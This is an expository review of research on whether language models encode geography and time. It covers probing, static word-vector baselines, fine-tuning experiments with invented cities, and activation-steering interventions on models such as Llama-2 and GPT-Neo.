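Barenholtz stresses that every method predicts the held-out coordinates worse than their mean would, but no probe has access to that mean in this test. Leaving out the Americas moves the average of the remaining places east, away from the Americas. If a group makes up a share $p$ of all items, the average of the rest is $1/(1-p)$ times as far from the group as the overall average is. The guess in the last row therefore scores well below zero. Its values are calculated from the number of places in each continent and the continents' approximate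 centers, so small differences from them are not meaningful.

The methods fail most clearly on longitude, where none does noticeably better than the baseline guess. The median errors for the Americas are between 142 and 153 degrees, which is about how far the Americas lie from the average longitude of everywhere else. For Oceania, GloVe, word2vec and Pythia miss by 168 to 181 degrees, so their predictions place Australia and New Zealand roughly in the Atlantic. This is probably because people write about Australian towns in much the same words as British and American ones.

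The methods do better on dates. All of them beat the guess, the language models by a wide margin. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error is 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe, while the guess would be off by more than 300. Even for deaths after 1815, later than anything in the training set, Llama-2 is off by 337 years and GloVe by 398, compared with about 600 for the guess. Both kinds of vector therefore contain some temporal order beyond the periods the probe was trained on, and Llama-2's is more accurate.

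The failure on longitude doesn't necessarily show that none of these representations contains a map, because a linear probe can fail on an unseen continent even if the map is perfect. Karkada and colleagues predict that positions appear in word vectors as waves. Suppose a vector encodes longitude exactly, as a point on a circle, with the sine of the longitude in one entry and the cosine in another. If we train a linear probe on places spread evenly from 20 degrees west to 150 degrees east, its R² on them is 0.99. But the same probe places Memphis, which is at 90 degrees west, at 35 degrees east, near Moscow's longitude. The weights that turn one part of the circle into a nearly straight line don't work on the rest of it.

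Kutluozen and colleagues give the same warning about their own tests on image models. Their measures, including one for how well a probe carries over to new conditions, give low scores to a property that a model encodes faithfully but along a curve.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, objected that Gurnee and Tegmark's model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never meet. But the line comes from the labels Gurnee and Tegmark gave the probe, and the activations could still represent longitude as a circle. A fairer test would predict each place's three coordinates on a sphere, as Konkol and colleagues did for word vectors.

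It would also leave out a region with known places on all sides. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with small language models whose training data he controlled. The models learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, with each city identified only by a code number. Park then added Atlantis, 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic. When the Atlantis cities were in the training data from the start, a probe trained only on real cities located them as accurately as any others. So a probe can locate a region it wasn't trained on when the model has a single map that includes that region.

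The outcome changed when Park added Atlantis later, through further training. When that training included questions about distance, the probe's errors were almost ten times as large as with other kinds of questions. The model had stored the Atlantis cities separately from its existing map, in a form the probe could not decode. A probe can therefore fail on some places even though the model has a map, because those places are not on it.

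Gurnee and Tegmark's own holdout test is closer to Park's than to Barenholtz's, because they left out one country at a time and kept its neighbors. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. When they left out a century instead, the error barely changed (0.115 to 0.119).

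The paper rightly calls placing a missing country near its neighbors weak evidence for a map, since a feature for Scandinavia would be enough to put a missing Norway near Sweden. Static vectors also contain this kind of regional information. Running the same test on the entity vectors would show whether placing a missing country requires more than that.

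## What the co-occurrence account leaves unexplained in language models

According to the co-occurrence account, coordinates and dates can be decoded from a language model because word co-occurrence already contains them. In its broad form, the account means only that the structure comes from text. This must be true of a model trained only on text, since even a sentence giving the latitude of Memphis is text.

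The narrow form of the co-occurrence account is that counts of word pairs are enough to explain the geographic and temporal structure in language models. This could be false, because text contains information that pair counts lose, as Avery and colleagues found with their invented cities.

Only the narrow version of the co-occurrence account can be tested. If it were complete, vectors built from pair counts over enough text would contain whatever a probe finds in a language model. Probes still locate places more accurately from Llama-2's activations than from any static vectors tested so far, and the account has yet to explain this difference.

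### Order within countries

Barenholtz tested how much geographic information remains in Llama-2-7B's activations after removing what static word vectors predict. He fitted a regression that predicts the activation for each place name from the average of its words' static vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on which static vectors he used. Removing the same share of variance in random directions barely changed R².

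Most of what the probe finds in Llama-2 is therefore in the static vectors too. But both contain each place's country, and that may be all they share. To test this, Barenholtz removed country membership by regressing the activations on a list of yes-or-no entries, one per country. A new probe then had an R² of at most 0.01, as expected, so he measured only how well it ordered places within each country. Finally, he removed whatever else the static vectors could predict. He did the same for people, using centuries instead of countries. The table gives the correlations within groups.

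| Removed from Llama-2-7B's activations | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country or century | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, and random directions | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, and static structure | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The probe recovers order within countries better when it does not also have to distinguish between countries. Squaring the correlations in the last two rows gives the share of variance within countries that the probe explains. Removing static structure lowers this share from 29 to 21 percent for latitude and from 27 to 15 percent for longitude, so more than half of Llama-2's order within countries remains.

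Some of that remainder may still come from co-occurrence. The static vectors in this test are averages over the words in a name, not entity vectors. With an ordinary probe, entity vectors score 0.25 at ordering latitudes within countries, compared with 0.07 for averaged GloVe vectors on the same places. Also removing what entity vectors can predict would probably lower the 0.46 further. The removal is also linear, so it can miss nonlinear shared structure.

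For dates, the static vectors account for nearly all of the order within centuries, but that order is weak, with a correlation of 0.13 that explains less than 2 percent of the variance. When Barenholtz combined the static vectors with Llama-2's activations, R² rose by at most 0.01.

### "May" and the words around it

Static vectors also can't adapt to a sentence, which is why Karkada and colleagues left "May" out of the circle of months in word vectors. They could include it in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where the activation for May joins the circle when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". The arrangement of the months' activations also becomes more circular from layer to layer.

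Co-occurrence could still explain May's position among the months. If someone labeled each "may" in Wikipedia as the month or the verb and counted the two separately, the month would presumably fall between April and June. But these counts would not explain how the model picks the right sense from the preceding words. Karkada and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theory.

Adding context before a place name doesn't always make a probe more accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark put various prompts before the names of places in the US and New York City. Asking Llama-2-70B for the location, or stating that the place was in the US or New York, made little difference to the probe's accuracy, while ten random tokens clearly reduced it.

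Their experiment with New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020 shows more directly that the layers gather information from context. A linear probe on Llama-2-70B predicted the publication date with an R² of 0.75, and probing a period added after the headline worked notably better than probing the headline's last token. A period has the same input vector after every headline, so any information about the date in its activation must come from the words before it. This doesn't show that the model does more than add up associations, though. Words such as "Brexit" can indicate a headline's date on their own, and averaged word vectors, which Barenholtz did not test on headlines, might also predict the date well.

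### A city known only by its distances

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new text, lets researchers introduce a place and control everything the model reads about it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and wrote about 5,000 training examples for each. Each example gave the city's distance or compass direction from a known city, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

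The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models which city each code stood for. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for picking one of the five at random. The models also gave the correct local food a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives came from neighboring countries, although the fine-tuning text never mentioned food.

Counts of how often the code appears with each city can't explain this. City 50337 never appears with Lyon or Brussels, so a method that places a city near its strongest co-occurrence partners would put it far from France. The information about its location is in the combination of the code, a known city and the distance between them. Three exact distances are generally enough to fix a point on the globe, but only if each distance is matched with the right city.

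However, the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 found the point on an internal map. Its original training text must have included many distances between real cities, so it could probably already estimate how far Paris is from Sydney. The easiest way to fit the new statements may have been to treat the code like the word "Paris", which would also produce the right answers about food. The models did worse on distances below 2,000 km, which wouldn't happen if they treated the code exactly like "Paris", but Treutlein and colleagues think this was because the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any in the fine-tuning text.

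They also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The inference therefore seems to happen during training, not when the model answers. GPT-4's average error on distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. The researchers had access to these models only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could not examine the activations.

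### Maps learned from code numbers

Park could examine the activations because he trained his own small transformers. He trained them only on statements such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. If he drew the cities at random, as his description suggests, the code for Paris appears with the code for Tokyo as often as with the code for Lyon, so the PMI of every pair of cities is close to zero. Counts of how often each city's code appears with each distance could show that a city is remote, because its distances are large, but not where it is.

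Transformers can learn geographic information that pair counts miss, as those in Park's experiment did. After one model was trained on seven kinds of question, the strongest components of its activations showed a recognizable world map without any labels. Ordinary text also contains such information, for instance that a town is 20 miles north of Memphis, but Park's experiment can't show how much of Llama-2's geography comes from it.

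The kind of question a model was trained on also affected how it arranged the cities. Training only on distances produced threads, training only on angles produced a sheet, and training only on compass directions produced separate clusters. A probe could recover coordinates from most of these models, so a good probe score is weak evidence of how a model arranges the cities.

When Park added Atlantis by fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the invented cities only in questions about distance, a very different result from that of Treutlein and colleagues. Fine-tuning on angles did carry over to the other kinds of question. Model size and the choice of cities may each explain part of the difference between the two studies. City 50337 was a new name for a city that GPT-3.5 already represented, whereas nothing in Park's model corresponded to Atlantis.

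*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) builds on Park's setup. The researchers trained the same small transformer 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about four cities, either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed cities from both groups. How well a model generalized depended on the representation it happened to form in its initial training. Word counts are the same in every run, so they can't account for these differences.

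### Changing the activation to change the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information they recover. They therefore searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose input or output weights resemble the probe's weights, and found some that track location or date. Nobody trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so the match suggests that the network reads or writes along these directions. They also did what they call "basic causal interventions" on the neurons, and consider the results strong evidence that the model uses the information.

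In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations of city names in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their prompt named a city and its district and ended with "is located in the country of". At layer 12, they moved the activation of the city name's last token in 80 steps to bring a probe's prediction either closer to the city's true coordinates or farther from them.

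Moving the activation away from the true coordinates reduced the accuracy of the model's answers by 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to its best, but these figures imply that it got about half the countries wrong and that better coordinates corrected hardly any of those answers. The large drop is also weak evidence, because moving an activation 80 steps away from the truth may push it so far from its normal range that the model can't answer anything.

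They also moved the activation for Tokyo toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires. This time, a separate classifier trained on GPT-Neo's last layer predicted the country. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the country it predicted didn't change. The result would be the same if the edit had weakened a feature for East Asia and strengthened one for South America, so it doesn't show that the model uses coordinates.

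The evidence for dates is clearer. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied six properties in Llama-2-13B, including birth year, latitude and longitude. They found the directions in the model's activations that best predicted its own answers, then moved its activations for other people and places along those directions. They kept the edits within the range that occurs in unedited activations, which makes the resulting changes easier to interpret than those from Chen and colleagues' 80 steps.

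The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. The table shows the model's answers after edits along three of the directions, which are numbered in the order the method found them.

| Edit (share of the full range) | First direction | Fifth direction | Sixth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
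| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |

The rank correlation between the edit and the answer is 0.98 for the fifth direction, 0.91 for the first and 0.39 for the sixth. Llama-2 therefore uses some of these directions when it states a year, but the years don't move evenly along a timeline. The edits had even less regular effects on the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a small German town. The answer jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, close to the populations of China and the world. The edits may partly steer the model toward numbers that are common in text.

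Other researchers have edited spatial relations between objects, a different task from geography. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), steering changed an object's stated position to "above" in all 100 attempts and to "below" in all 100, but to "behind" in only 5 of 100. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that replacing activations in the middle layers reliably changed the answers to spatial puzzles. However, the spatial information largely disappeared by the last layers, and little of it was shared between different kinds of puzzle. A model's use of spatial information therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

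### An accurate map and wrong turns

A model that gives wrong answers may still have an internal map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on Manhattan routes written as sequences of turns. The street map they reconstructed from one model's routes contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the real layout.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of a model trained on random walks through the same streets. They could decode 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then edited the activation so that the model's encoded position was next to the destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, on at least one route, the model's next move was one that would reach the destination from the new position. The model therefore uses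 these encoded positions to choose its turns.

The model made an illegal move in 8.5 percent of long rides between distant points. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these errors to overlap between the representations of different intersections. The signal for the true position can weaken on long rides, and the model then moves as if it were somewhere else. Strengthening that signal removed much of the error.

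Intersections with the same legal moves have more similar representations than intersections that are close together, so the representations don't simply copy the street plan. The distributional hypothesis would predict this, because the same words can follow intersections with the same legal moves. But the model also encodes which intersection each move leads to, and it uses this information to navigate.

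### Origin, form and use

The map of Manhattan comes entirely from sequences of words, and the model still uses it. Knowing where a structure comes from therefore doesn't tell us what form it takes or whether the model uses it. Similarly, an archaeologist could use Tobler and Wineburg's map of Cappadocia to decide where to dig, even though it comes only from names on clay tablets.

A match between a model's activations and the world does not show that the model uses that match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the match can be a side effect. If activations reflect word statistics, and word statistics reflect geography, a probe will find geography even if the model uses only the statistics. Williams argues that activations represent the world only if the model's processing responds to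 their structure and the model's success depends on how well that structure matches the world.

Interventions test whether processing responds, but it is harder to decide what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and almost nobody had written about it yet. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about the next word in most texts. Williams argues that training determines whether the model's task is to give the true answer or the probable word. Training on text prediction rewards the probable word, while later training on human ratings can reward the true answer. Gurnee and Tegmark probed base versions of Llama-2, which were trained only to predict text. By Williams's standard, this makes it harder to show that the activations represent places and not just text about places.

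Much of the disagreement over Gurnee and Tegmark's maps comes from treating these questions as one. They contrasted an "enormous collection of superficial statistics" with coherent representations of the world, which implies that statistics cannot be coherent. Karkada and colleagues show that pair counts alone can produce orderly circles and maps. They consider these shapes important because models compute with them, for example when adding months. Their account of how the shapes arise is well supported for months and years, but less so for places.

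When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole type of place out of the probe's training, the average error on that type for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This suggests that the model encodes the locations of different types of place in much the same way, although static vectors might give a similar result.

Barenholtz argues only that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, and his results support this. He does not claim that language models lack internal models. He leaves intervention evidence aside because static vectors have no behavior to compare. He also proposes a better test, which would use places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbors suggest, such as a small town described as Norwegian but with a Spanish-sounding name.

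Marcus was right that deriving geography from text was not new, and right to ask whether models use it. His stronger claim, that such correlations are no substitute for a map, is harder to defend now that interventions have shown that models make some use of decoded directions. But those experiments mostly changed the year or country a model stated, while Marcus wants a model that supports reliable inference about new questions, and there is still little evidence for that.

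Gurnee and Tegmark's probe places a number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis suggested asking the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one, and bet that its answer would not match the distance between the probe's positions. He may well be right, but the error may exist only in the probe's output, because a probe that allows for noise shrinks its predictions toward the average location, which lies east of America. A correct answer might come from a better map than the probe recovered, or from a distance memorized from text. A wrong answer would also be ambiguous, because the Manhattan model shows that a transformer can have an accurate map and still make mistakes when using it.
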